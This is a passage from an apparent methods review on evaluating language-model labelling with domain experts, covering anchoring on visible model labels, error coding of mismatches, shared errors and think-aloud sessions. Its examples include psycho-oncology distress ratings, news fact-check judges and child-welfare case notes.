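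A much smaller comparison found little effect. In *Divide, Cache, Conquer* (Langner, Eliasz and colleagues, 2025), two annotators checked a model's labels for whether each of 40 Polish texts would evoke each of 24 emotions and other qualities in a reader. Agreement between the annotators, and between each annotator and the model, was 70% to 80%. When the annotators then labelled without seeing the model's answers, agreement fell only slightly, but the work took about 50% longer, so the team showed the labels again for a further 160 texts.

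That was a sensible choice for a project with limited time, but there is little evidence for it. The paper does not describe the two annotators as domain experts, report the size of the fall, or state whether the blind round used new texts. If that round used the same 40, the annotators had already seen the model's answers and may have remembered some of them.

### Explanations that persuade

Many tools display an explanation with the label. In *The Explanation Makes Sense*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) tested whether the length of the explanation matters. They asked 124 American crowdworkers, again not domain experts, to classify short news extracts as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. Participants gave their own answer, saw GPT-4o's label with an explanation of either one sentence or three bullet points, and then answered again.

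Participants changed 7.5% of their answers after a brief explanation and 19.9% after a detailed one. The difference was clearer when their first answer disagreed with the model's label. They switched to that label in 10 of 68 such cases after a brief explanation and in 32 of 76 after a detailed one.

The reference label for each extract was the political rating of the outlet that had published it. The model matched this rating for only 49% of the judgements, while two trained researchers matched it for 90% and 82% of the same articles, so participants had little reason to trust the model's labels. After they saw those labels, their own matches rose from 68% to 76% where the model matched the rating and fell from 26% to 18% where it did not. These changes cancelled out, so their overall match rate stayed at 47%. Their confidence still rose, by almost exactly the same amount whether or not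 the model's label matched the rating.

The two kinds of explanation came from separate runs of the model, so the labels also differed for eight of the 60 articles. The result holds without those articles, though it is still based on only 51 changed answers. Nobody saw a label without an explanation or was asked to reconsider without help, so the study can't show how many people would have changed their minds anyway. It does suggest that a longer explanation is not a safeguard, because it gives the reader more reasons to agree as well as more to check.

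An earlier study, *Closing the Loop* (Bertaglia, Huber and colleagues, 2023), did involve domain experts, though only four. It asked volunteers to decide from the captions of 200 Instagram posts whether each post was sponsored. Two experts in advertising law saw only the captions. Two others also saw key phrases and a short explanation from GPT-3.5, such as that a discount code indicated a partnership. Neither pair saw the model's label. Majority agreement with that label was 77.5% for the pair who saw only captions and 92% for the pair who also saw explanations.

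Because each pair had different people, the gap could reflect how those four lawyers happen to read captions. Four non-experts who labelled the posts both ways showed a smaller rise, from 78.5% to 87%, but they were seeing the posts for a second time. The study was mainly about improving agreement between annotators, and the legal experts with explanations did agree with each other more often, on 83% of posts compared with 76.5%. They also labelled more posts as sponsored, 66.5% compared with 57.25%. Bertaglia and colleagues had instructed the model to favour "sponsored" in doubtful cases. If the explanations did influence the experts, labels that looked like independent legal opinion may partly reflect that instruction.

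### Professionals and deliberately wrong answers

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors follow a model when it is wrong. Twenty doctors training in radiology read 15 invented reports of breast scans, assigned each to a standard risk category and recommended what to do next. Each report came with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer, which was correct in one version and deliberately wrong in the other. Each doctor saw only one version of each report, assigned at random.

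| Correct recommendations | With a correct estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten doctors early in training | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Ten doctors late in training | 90.7% | 89.3% |

When the report described a cancer and the estimate wrongly suggested a low risk, the less experienced doctors' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%. The more experienced doctors were hardly affected. They typically rated their confidence in a wrong estimate at 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the less experienced doctors.

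This is encouraging for evaluations that use real experts, but the wrong estimates were easy to spot because they differed from the correct ones by at least 33 percentage points. Doctors also rated their trust in each estimate, which may have prompted them to check it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older study of mammograms in which experience gave less protection. The 27 radiologists saw suggested categories that were always correct for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. However, images may be harder to judge than written reports, and the first ten correct suggestions had given the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

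Dusunceli Atman and colleagues had no group that worked without an estimate. Their results therefore show the difference between good and bad advice, but not whether the doctors would do better with the tool or without it. Suppose that people get a share u of cases right unaided, c with a correct label and w with a wrong one. If the model is right on a share p of cases, showing its labels helps only when

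p × c + (1 − p) × w > u

For the less experienced doctors, c is 0.773 and w is 0.453. If they would have got 65% right unaided, the tool helps as long as it is right more than 62% of the time. If they would have got 75% right, it has to be right 93% of the time. (Real models make more of their mistakes on hard cases, where people also need the most help, so the true threshold could differ.)

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals that included a no-advice baseline. It found that correct advice greatly improved their decisions, while wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice.

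### When visible labels are the better choice

Reviewing with the model's labels visible can still be the right choice. If people will use those labels as a starting point, an evaluator needs to know how well the people and the model perform together, and a blind test cannot show that. Seeing a label can also help an expert notice something they overlooked. In Najera and colleagues' study of food-policy comments, for example, the annotator broadened a label after reading a passage that a model had picked out.

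Visible labels can also save a lot of time. In a randomised trial by Chomutare, Svenning and colleagues (2025), *Artificial Intelligence to Improve Clinical Coding Practice in Scandinavia*, 15 nurses, physicians and other professionals with experience of assigning diagnosis codes to hospital notes each coded ten long notes and ten short ones. They coded one set with a tool that suggested five to seven codes per note. The tool cut the median time for long notes by 123 seconds, or 46%, but made no significant difference for short ones.

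Accuracy was also higher with the tool (67% versus 62% on long notes, and 70% versus 60% on short ones), but differences of this size could easily be chance in such a small trial. A senior coder had labelled the notes separately, so participants could not raise their scores just by agreeing with the tool. This makes the result more informative than an F1 computed from reviewers' corrections.

The crowdworkers in Schroeder and colleagues' study saved no time, perhaps because they had only 20 labels to consider. The Scandinavian tool covered 415 codes, and suggestions are more useful when the alternative is searching a long list. Showing several codes may also reduce anchoring, since the coder has to choose between them, but the trial did not test this.

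Trials may concentrate on time because it is easier to measure than anchoring. *Evaluating real-world deployment of an HL7-CDA-aligned LLM for ICD-10-CM coding* describes a 13-week randomised trial in which hospital coding specialists worked either by hand or with AI. Its hypotheses concerned efficiency and satisfaction. Good results on both would not rule out anchoring, because a coder who accepted every suggestion would be very fast and might also be satisfied.

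Schroeder and colleagues suggest reducing the model's influence by showing people its confidence scores or alternative labels. Confidence scores may not help much, because the Department for Transport found that the probabilities its models gave for their answers were close to 100% every time, even when reviewers thought the answers were wrong.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

An evaluator could measure anchoring by having experts label the same texts from the same list, with chance deciding who sees the model's label. For example, 20 experts could each label 120 texts, in two sets of 60:

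| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| First ten experts | No labels | 48 labels from the model, 12 deliberately wrong |
| Other ten experts | 48 labels from the model, 12 deliberately wrong | No labels |

Each text then has ten answers from people who saw a label and ten from people who did not. Half of each group should begin with the unlabelled set, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally. Comparing the two halves also shows whether people label differently after getting used to the model's answers.

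For each planted label, the effect of anchoring is the share of experts who choose it when they see it, minus the share who choose it when they don't. Subtracting the second share accounts for experts who might have chosen a plausible wrong label anyway. Planting labels on the historians' "useful or misleading" sheet would have measured only how many people accept them, not how many accept them because they saw them.

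Suppose experts choose the planted label in 10% of answers when it is hidden and 25% when it is shown. With 240 answers in each condition, and the same allowance as before for similarity among one person's answers (ρ = 0.1), this 15-point difference has a margin of error of about ten points either way. That is precise enough to detect an effect of this size but not to compare one label with another. With five experts instead of 20, the margin would be about 19 points, and the study could easily miss the effect.

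An earlier blind test is a good source of realistic planted labels. For the transport tool, these would include themes that are related to a response but not mentioned in it. Where texts can have several labels, the evaluator should also remove some correct ones to see how often experts fail to add the missing labels. Planting errors in a fifth of the displayed labels is a high rate, and experts who notice it may become more careful than they would be with a tool that is nearly always right. The experiment may therefore underestimate anchoring in everyday use.

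Researchers should not plant wrong labels in live cases, where they could affect a patient or a client. Hiding labels at random is much safer. The Department for Transport could have hidden the tool's themes for half of its 720 responses and had the same researchers label those responses from scratch. The questions, the themes and the people would have been the same in both conditions. A service that is already running could do this for a few per cent of its texts, and would need only the extra time to label them.

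## Experts sorting errors by type and cause

When the model's label differs from the reference label, the model may have misread the text, the expert may have misread it, or the text may support both labels. A score counts all these mismatches the same way. Edit logs like Consult's record what a reviewer changed but not why, so they don't distinguish the cases either. In error coding, an expert reviews each mismatch, decides what happened and assigns a cause. The counts for each type of error can help a developer decide whether to change the prompt, the label definition or the reference labels.

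### How to code errors

Evaluators first collect all the mismatches, or a random sample if there are too many to read. They give the expert the text, the label definition and the two labels in random order, without saying which is the model's. Otherwise the expert may side with a colleague, or with a tool they already trust. Any explanation the model wrote would reveal which label is the model's, so it should stay hidden until the expert has reached a verdict. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a rater who checked 60 passages per label judged each passage only against the label definition, and used the model's explanation just to find the relevant words and classify any error. The paper acknowledges some risk of anchoring, because the rater had read the explanation.

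Next, the expert decides whether the text settles the question. If it does, the expert records which label is wrong, or that both are; otherwise, the case is ambiguous. Tai and Li also check the codebook, sorting mismatches into model errors, faulty reference labels, flaws in the written rules that rewording would fix, and cases that would need a new rule. They read five documents for each common confusion, or up to ten if the cause was unclear, and reworded a rule only if the same flaw explained most of them. With the reworded codebooks, fewer of these errors occurred on documents not used in the diagnosis. A test like this checks the assigned cause, which is otherwise only the expert's best guess.

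For each definite error, the expert picks a cause from a list with written definitions. A second expert repeats the procedure on a sample without seeing the first expert's verdicts, and the evaluators report how often the two agreed on the verdict and how often they agreed on the cause. They should also publish the number of errors of each type and the number of texts the model labelled, since percentages of errors can mislead on their own.

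### Distress in cancer patients

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Distress Rating in Korean Psycho-Oncology Interviews*, followed most of this procedure. Three psychiatrists who specialize in treating cancer patients interviewed 101 people. They rated each person from 0 to 3 on 39 items, which covered psychiatric and physical symptoms and how much these interfered with the person's life. A rating of 2 or more meant that an item was clinically significant. Three models then rated the same items from the transcripts. In separating significant from insignificant items, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.837, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.813 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.775. (Newer models have since replaced all three.)

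Ratings by a model and a psychiatrist fell on opposite sides of the threshold in 904 of nearly 11,800 comparisons. Another psychiatrist sorted all 904 mismatches into ambiguous cases, where the transcript was insufficient or equivocal, and definite over- or underestimates by the model. Each definite error was then assigned one of eight causes. In the table, the first number in each pair is for overestimates and the second is for underestimates.

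| Cause | What the model did | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria application | Misjudged frequency, duration or effect on daily life | 35 / 41 | 76 / 13 | 81 / 13 |
| Implicit cues | Missed or over-read an indirect sign of emotion | 9 / 23 | 25 / 44 | 17 / 71 |
| Other information | Used evidence about a different symptom | 11 / 5 | 13 / 2 | 6 / 1 |
| Construct misclassification | Matched the patient's words to the wrong concept | 1 / 7 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 8 |
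| Somatic confounding | Confused physical and psychiatric symptoms | 7 / 0 | 11 / 0 | 12 / 0 |
| Comprehension | Misread what the patient literally said | 3 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 7 / 3 |
| Personality attribution | Confused a lasting trait with a symptom | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Temporal misalignment | Misjudged whether a symptom was recent | 3 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 13 / 0 |
| All definite errors | | 73 / 78 | 145 / 68 | 141 / 96 |
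| Ambiguous cases | | 97 | 88 | 118 |

The first two causes account for 448 of the 601 definite errors, or 75%. Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 overestimated mostly because their threshold for a significant symptom was too low, and underestimated mostly because they missed indirect signs of distress. A stricter threshold might correct many of the overestimates, but it would not help the models detect those signs. GPT-4o misapplied the criteria about equally often in both directions, so moving its threshold would mainly replace one type of error with the other. Kim and colleagues suggest that prompts should define the severity levels more clearly, but they have not tested this.

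Ambiguous cases made up 39% of GPT-4o's mismatches, the largest share of any model, compared with 29% of Claude 3.5's. The two models had similar numbers of ambiguous mismatches (97 and 88), and GPT-4o's share was higher mainly because it made fewer definite errors. The same passage often caused trouble for more than one model, just as errors cluster where experts disagree. The 303 ambiguous mismatches came from only 170 combinations of patient and item.

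Some of these cases still count as model errors, because the prompt told the models to give a lower score when the evidence was unclear. In 219 of the 303 ambiguous cases (all overestimates minus the definite ones), the model rated the symptom as significant and the psychiatrist did not. If the transcript really was unclear, the model did not follow its instructions. In the other 84 cases, the psychiatrist may have relied on a facial expression or tone of voice that the transcript did not capture.

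### Which label the psychiatrist could see

Kim and colleagues hid only which of the three models had produced a rating. The psychiatrist who sorted the mismatches saw the clinician's rating, the model's rating and the model's explanation, and so always knew which rating was the clinician's. The categories also do not include clinician mistakes, so every definite error is attributed to the model.

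The clinicians' ratings seem reliable. An independent psychiatrist re-rated 30 interviews without seeing the original scores, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely (intraclass correlation 0.911, where 1 is perfect agreement). But if the clinicians made occasional slips while interviewing and scoring at the same time, many of those slips would be among the mismatches, so some of the 601 definite errors may be the clinicians' mistakes.

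There is no clear sign that the explanations persuaded the psychiatrist that a wrong rating was defensible, though they could have. Claude 3.5 wrote the best-structured explanations, with the most supporting quotations, yet it had the smallest share of ambiguous cases.

A second reviewer, also blind to which model was involved, classified 150 of the mismatches. The two reviewers agreed on whether a case was ambiguous or definite with a kappa of 0.82, which is high for such a judgement. This figure does not cover the eight causes, so telling a misapplied threshold from a missed cue, for example, still depends largely on one psychiatrist's view.

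### When the experts may be wrong

In *NewsBench*, Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) allowed for the possibility that the model was right. NewsBench, developed by the company Forum AI, tests how well chatbots answer questions about news and politics. It includes an AI judge that labels each factual claim in an answer as true or false, searching the web where necessary. To test the judge, experts with fact-checking experience labelled about 300 claims, and senior experts settled their disagreements. The judge's macro F1 against these labels was 0.69.

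The experts often disagreed with each other too (alpha 0.39). A companion paper, *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026), gives the company's minimum alpha as 0.67 and its target F1 as above 0.70, and describes the company's work on factual accuracy as being at an earlier stage than the rest. Wilde and colleagues found that most of the experts' disagreement was about how strict to be. For instance, experts could agree on the facts behind a claim that "most states" hold a certain view but disagree on whether those facts were enough to support "most".

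Senior fact-checkers then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had called false and the experts had called true. In 60% of them, the judge was right or the claim was ambiguous in a way the reviewers could identify. For example, one answer stated that all restrictions on Iran's missile programme had expired, when some remained, which a strict reader would call false but a lenient one might accept as roughly true. Wilde and colleagues estimate that about 85% of all the judge's "false" labels were correct or defensible, including those the experts had agreed with from the start.

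This makes the judge look much better than 0.69 does, but it does not provide a corrected score. The review covered far more disputed claims than the 300-claim test could have contained, so it must have included claims from outside the test. The 60% also combines cases where the judge was right with cases where the claim was merely arguable. The reference label should change only where the judge was right, because the experts' rule was to call a claim false only when the evidence clearly contradicted it.

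This distinction also makes a large difference in *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026). An annotator re-examined 442 sentences about abortion on which GPT-5.2 and the original labels differed over whether the sentence argued for a position, against it or neither. The annotator considered 205 of them borderline. Together with the few clear cases in which the annotator sided with the model, these made up the 47% of mismatches counted as "right or ambiguous". But the annotator chose the model's label in only 87 cases (20%), and the paper treats the other 355 as real model errors.

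Suppose that experts call 75 of 300 claims false, and the judge flags 122, of which 57 match the experts' labels. The macro F1 is 0.69, which counts the other 65 flags as errors. On review, 39 of those 65 (60%) turn out to be right or arguable.

| Number of the 39 on which the judge was right | Macro F1 after correcting those labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 |
| 16 (the same proportion as in the abortion study) | 0.76 |
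| 39 | 0.85 |

Wilde and colleagues would need to publish the split before anyone could say where their judge falls in this range. They would also need to review the false claims the judge missed, since correcting only one kind of mismatch can distort the balance between precision and recall.

Hier, Srinivasula and Carrithers (2026), in *Note-Level Phenotyping of Multiple-Sclerosis Notes by a Large Language Model*, were more cautious with a similar finding. GPT-5.2 labelled symptoms in 100 neurology notes and produced 83 apparent false positives. On review, 45 of these were probably valid symptoms missing from the human labels. The others had recognizable causes, such as treating a resolved symptom as current or inferring a symptom from a prescription. Hier and colleagues left the original score unchanged and used the review only to describe the errors. That was sensible, because they had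 not reviewed the model's 22 apparent misses, and the neurologist who settled the reference labels was also one of the two annotators.

### Equal F1, unequal harm

Knowing the cause of an error does not reveal how much harm it does. Suppose that two classifiers each look for substance problems in 1,000 case notes, 100 of which mention one. Both find 80 of these, miss 20 and raise 20 false alarms, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.80 for both. A social worker then sorts their errors:

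| Type of error | Harm | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a parent's current drug use while a child is at home | Serious | 2 | 14 |
| Misses a problem already recorded elsewhere in the file | Minor | 18 | 6 |
| Enters a prescribed medicine in a parent's record as drug abuse | Serious | 3 | 15 |
| Flags a note about a neighbour, which the caseworker spots at once | Minor | 17 | 5 |
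| Serious errors | | 5 | 29 |

If the agency considers a serious error ten times as harmful as a minor one, classifier A's errors total 5 × 10 + 35 = 85 and classifier B's total 29 × 10 + 11 = 301. The weight of ten is debatable, but A is better as long as a serious error counts for more than a minor one.

In the Korean study, GPT-4o had a slightly higher F1 than Claude 3.5, but it missed 106 items that psychiatrists had rated as significant, while Claude missed 90. Claude made more overestimates, with 211 compared with GPT-4o's 142. A hospital that gives every flagged patient a short follow-up call might prefer Claude, whereas one with a long waiting list for psychiatrists might not.

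Experts can directly grade how harmful errors are. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), a model gave 1,664 answers, and an oncologist reviewed 78 that an automatic grader had marked wrong. The oncologist judged 15 to be correct, 15 to contain clinically insignificant errors and 48 to contain significant ones. Those 48 are about 3% of all answers, but this excludes any significant errors in answers the grader had marked correct.

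A severity scale is more informative if experts also apply it to human disagreements. *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance* does this with a system that answers questions about patients with a blood cancer. A senior haematologist graded the severity of all 115 of the system's departures from the expert consensus in one test run, using categories matching those for disagreements between experts. A hospital can then compare how often the system and its doctors seriously depart from the consensus, as well as how often they depart from it at all.

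It helps to record an error's cause and its harm in separate columns. When a developer and domain experts drew up error codes for *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), the experts included "misleading". The team later removed it from the list of error types because many different errors can mislead a reader. That reason is sound, but a second column for harm would have kept what the experts wanted to record.

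### Why causes are hard to agree on

The high kappa in the Korean study is weak evidence of agreement about the causes of errors, because people can agree that an answer is wrong and still disagree about why. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, found an extreme case with maths problems, where an AI inspector and native speakers of 11 languages judged the same 179 solutions. Their kappa was 0.93 on whether the answer was correct, but only 0.09 on whether the solver had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it.

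Most of this gap came from differences in the instructions. Two sets of human reviewers given the same definition and example agreed at a kappa of 0.66 on the cases they could decide. When Beesetty gave the inspector those instructions word for word, its kappa with the second set of reviewers rose from 0.15 to 0.64. An evaluator who finds low agreement on a cause should therefore try rewriting the definition before discarding the cause.

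Causes can also overlap. Half of the failures in Beesetty's study showed evidence of more than one category, but the software assigned only the first that applied. The share of "noticed and dropped" failures ranged from 26% to 76%, depending on the order in which the software checked the categories. The distress ratings could have the same problem. If a model overlooks a patient's hint about sleepless nights and therefore rates the symptom as mild, one psychiatrist might blame a missed cue and another a misapplied criterion. Evaluators can let experts record several causes, or they can publish a rule for which one takes priority.

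The list of causes depends on who writes it and when. The developer and the experts behind the *Expert Schema* produced 49 codes in total, but only 20 were common to both. Experts who write categories after reading the errors will describe those errors well, but may include categories that reflect quirks of the sample. *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management* instead drafted its categories from earlier research. Categories drafted this way are less likely to fit one sample too closely, but they may not cover an unfamiliar error. The study's two coders trained for two hours, practised on five answers and then reached an average kappa of 0.84.

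A reasonable compromise is to draft the list on half of the mismatches, finalize the definitions, and use the other half for the published counts. An "other cause" option would show how many errors the list doesn't cover. In a similar check of the *Expert Schema*, domain experts commented on errors without having seen the list, and all seven of its final categories reappeared in their comments.

### Errors that both sides share

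Error coding normally starts from mismatches, so it misses every text on which the model and the reference label are wrong in the same way. This matters if evaluators use the results to correct the score, but not if they only want to describe the mismatches. The FDA, which regulates medical tests in the US, advises against such corrections in its guidance on diagnostic studies and gives an example with 220 patients. A new test and an older one agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A definitive test is then used on the nine disagreements and shows that the new test was right in eight. If the investigators correct only those eight results, agreement rises to 99.5%.

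In the example, however, both tests were wrong about seven of the 211 patients on whom they agreed. The new test was right for 212 of the 220 patients, or 96.4%. This kind of correction cannot lower the agreement, because it can turn mismatches into matches but not the reverse. The FDA points out that even settling the disagreements by tossing a coin would raise it.

The same thing can happen with text. In the example of 300 claims, correcting 16 labels in the judge's favour raised the macro F1 from 0.69 to 0.76. The judge and the experts had also agreed that 160 claims were true. If 16 of those were false, the score would fall to 0.71, erasing most of the improvement.

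Human annotators can share errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), first-pass annotators checked sections of medical text for errors. They agreed on 1,339 sections, only six of which they had marked as containing an error. Against these labels, an AI judge had an F1 of 0.04, because nearly all of its flags counted as false alarms. Against labels that medical experts had adjudicated, its F1 was 0.80, while the first-pass annotators had found only 21% of the errors. The expert labels covered a somewhat different set of sections, which may explain part of the increase, but an evaluator who trusted the labels the first-pass annotators agreed on would still have rejected a useful judge.

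Evaluators can estimate the error rate among agreed cases by mixing a random sample of them with the mismatches, without telling the expert which are which. In the Korean study, GPT-4o and the psychiatrist fell on the same side of the threshold for 3,683 ratings. If an expert re-read a random 150 of these and found no mistakes, the evaluators could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of the agreed ratings were wrong. There could still be more than 70 errors among them, about half as many as the 151 definite errors among the mismatches.

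## Think-aloud sessions and interviews on how experts reach a label

In a think-aloud session, an expert says what they are thinking while they label a text, so a researcher can hear which words they notice, what they already know and where they hesitate. When a psychiatrist only codes a model's error as a missed cue, researchers can't tell from the code how the psychiatrist noticed the cue. In an interview, the expert explains the judgement afterwards. These explanations are easier to collect than think-aloud reports, but they are less reliable evidence of how the expert chose the label.

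### Thinking aloud and explaining

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the theory behind the think-aloud method when many of their colleagues distrusted people's reports about their own minds. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), they argued that the reliability of a report depends on what the researcher asks for. People can report what they are currently attending to because it is still in short-term memory, and saying it aloud shouldn't change the course of their thinking. But if asked about something they never attended to, such as the motive for a quick choice, they have to infer an answer. Ericsson and Simon cite earlier research in which people explaining their own behaviour were no better than observers at identifying what had influenced it.

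Delay causes similar problems. After a series of decisions, people remember little about any one of them, and a general question such as "How did you do these tasks?" can lead them to piece together an account from whatever they recall. In *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), people who spoke while deciding said more than people who recalled a decision afterwards, and revealed more about the steps that led to it.

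*How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life* (Ericsson and Simon, 1998) also distinguishes thinking aloud from explaining. Someone who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud produces fragments such as "carry the 2" and "fourteen". Explaining the calculation to a listener takes full sentences in a sensible order, which encourages a more orderly method and usually improves performance. This can distort an evaluation, because an expert who has to justify every label may read more carefully than they do at work. People tend to explain themselves to whoever is listening, so Ericsson and Simon recommend warm-up tasks, such as that multiplication, in which participants practise voicing thoughts without explaining them.

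The wording of questions matters too. In their 1980 paper, Ericsson and Simon point out that people can easily say they used subgoals to solve a problem even if they did not, whereas naming a specific, relevant subgoal is much better evidence that they did. For the same reason, a researcher shouldn't ask a caseworker "Did you consider the family's history?", because almost any caseworker would say yes.

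### Running a session with a classifier

The researcher can choose texts from an earlier blind test, including some that the expert and the model labeled the same way. The two may have reached the same label for different reasons, which an F1 score cannot show.

After the warm-up and a practice text, the expert reads the first text aloud or silently and says whatever comes to mind until they settle on a label. If they fall silent, the researcher says only "keep talking". Asking "why?" would make the expert explain instead of think aloud, and asking "did you notice the date?" would point them to a piece of evidence. After recording the label, the researcher can ask which words mattered, what else the expert would want to know, and what change to the text would have changed the label.

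After the expert has recorded a label, the researcher shows them the model's label and asks for a response. The researcher should hide any explanation from the model until the expert has responded to the label alone. The expert may change their mind, but the researcher keeps the first label on record because seeing the model's label can anchor the expert's judgement.

Afterwards, the researchers transcribe the recording, divide the transcript into short segments and code each one. Two people should code the segments independently. They should separate remarks made before the model's label appeared from those made after it, because the later remarks are reactions to the label.

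Here is an invented example. An agency uses the label "substance problem" when "a parent's alcohol or drug use is affecting the care of a child", and a caseworker reads this note:

> Home visit, 4 pm. Mum smelled of wine but was steady and had dinner on. Says she's "back at meetings". Children well. Gran is having them Friday.

| Stage | Caseworker's words (invented) | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking aloud | "Wine at four... steady, though." | Evidence in the text |
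| Thinking aloud | "Back at meetings... so she'd stopped? That'd be in the spring notes." | Missing context |
| Thinking aloud, then labelling the note "substance problem" | "Kids are fine... no, I'd still flag it. I don't wait for something to happen." | Different threshold |
| After seeing that the model gave no label | "But Gran's having them because of this. That is their care being affected." | Disputed definition |

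This would count as one missed label in a score, but the codes point to several possible remedies. Giving the model earlier notes might supply the missing context, which rewording the definition could not do. The agency would have to decide how much evidence justifies a flag and whether a precautionary stay with a grandparent counts as "affecting the care of a child".

The coding is debatable. "I'd still flag it" may reflect what the caseworker has inferred about the mother's history rather than a generally low threshold. The last remark may be a defence the caseworker thought of only after seeing the model disagree. That remark also depends on an assumption, since the note gives no reason for the visit to the grandmother.

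### Does talking change the answer?

Think-aloud sessions would reveal little about experts' ordinary work if talking changed how they label texts. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how talking affects people playing an arithmetic game in which they combine four numbers to make 24. They asked 640 people to think aloud and gave 60 others no such instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group found a solution in 49% of attempts, compared with 53% for the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds instead of 117.7, and this difference was statistically significant.

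The slower pace may explain part of the lower success rate, because each attempt ended after three minutes. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded about a fifth of the think-aloud attempts because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task. If people tended to go quiet on the problems they found hardest, those exclusions would have made the think-aloud group look better than it was.

Thinking aloud did not noticeably change which problems people found hard. Wurgaft and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis of 94 studies that found no evidence that it changes behaviour. These findings are reassuring but may not apply to labelling, because finding a sum that makes 24 is different from deciding whether a note describes neglect. Evaluators can check the effect on their own task by having each expert label a random half of the texts while thinking aloud and the other half in silence. Until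 they have done so, they shouldn't use labels from think-aloud sessions as reference labels.

People may also leave out much of what they notice. In *Data evaluation processes of different-sized datasets* (2026), Benz, Taha and Vorholzer tracked the eye movements of 20 physics students as they interpreted graphs of an object's position and the force on it. Each student worked on one set of graphs in silence and another while thinking aloud. Thinking aloud did not significantly change where they looked, although Benz and colleagues warn that such a small study could have missed an effect.

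They also conclude that the students voiced only part of what they saw. The force data received about 60% of the students' fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot), but only about 42% of the spoken references and 38% of the references in their written justifications. Speech and writing therefore emphasized different things from gaze, although these percentages are shares of different totals and don't measure how much anyone left unsaid. A researcher can't assume that a caseworker overlooked a sentence just because the caseworker never mentioned it.

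### Case history and discretion in child welfare

Ordinary discussions, not just formal think-aloud sessions, can reveal how practitioners judge texts. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that wanted to know why some families stayed involved with it for so long. Caseworkers draw up a service plan of activities with each family, such as attending a treatment programme. The researchers had Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on an agency's own computers, summarize each case note and decide whether the summary indicated progress on an activity.

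The first author read all 6,031 notes from 100 families, labelled them and discussed unclear ones with two co-authors who work at the agency. The model agreed with these labels best on short cases:

| Length of the family's case | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes that the model labelled relevant | Relevant notes that the model missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 0.604 | 26.5% | 13.5% |
| 146–232 days | 0.550 | 32.4% | 13.5% |
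| 233–387 days | 0.402 | 47.0% | 14.6% |
| 388–840 days | 0.470 | 38.2% | 13.4% |

The model missed about the same share of relevant notes however long the case was, but raised more false alarms on longer cases. Because Moon and colleagues had removed names to protect families, when a plan required a particular parent to do something, the model accepted a note about anyone doing it. It also treated any mention of support as relevant to a plan to build a "support system", which has a specific meaning in child welfare. Many of the misses involved acronyms or the names of local services, which the model could not connect to an activity.

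Other cases were hard for people too. One plan said the agency would help two separated parents work with a family mediator. The parents were in such conflict that the caseworker reluctantly acted as a go-between to arrange visits with the children. The agency's co-authors thought managers might consider the notes about this irrelevant, because mediation is not one of a caseworker's main duties. But they also said caseworkers often go beyond those duties to build rapport with families, so the notes could be relevant. The correct label depends on whose view of the job it should reflect.

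In another case, the plan's goal was for a parent to show parenting suited to the children's ages. The parent cancelled a visit, which happens in all kinds of cases and seemed harmless. After many more cancellations, it became clear that the parent was not meeting the goal. The agency's co-authors agreed that cancellations can be relevant, but that people can tell only in retrospect. The model processed one note at a time, so it could not detect the pattern. A stronger model with access to the whole file could detect it, but the agency would still have to decide whether to relabel the first cancellation.

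A researcher with only the texts and the label definition would probably have attributed many such disagreements to the model. But Moon and colleagues give examples of ambiguous notes without counting them, and they don't report how often two practitioners would have independently chosen the same label. So it is unclear how much of the fall in kappa comes from ambiguity and how much from missing names and unfamiliar acronyms. Kappa was also slightly higher for the longest cases than for the next longest, so case length does not fully explain the difficulty.

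### Reading the summary before the text

The order in which experts see the material can affect how they judge it. For *DECODE* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues asked three researchers who study how language models work internally to judge automatic descriptions of "features", patterns of activity inside a model that respond to particular kinds of text. For each feature, the screen showed example texts that activated it, several descriptions written by language models, and short phrases summarizing what those descriptions had in common. The researchers decided whether the descriptions fitted the examples, as a clinician might compare a label's definition with case notes.

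One of the three researchers read the summary phrases before the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The researcher searched the examples for that idea, found few matches and marked the descriptions as inadequate. On a closer look later, the researcher saw that the examples expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same researcher reversed two other decisions in a similar way. The other two researchers, who formed their own idea from the examples first, made no reversals of this kind.

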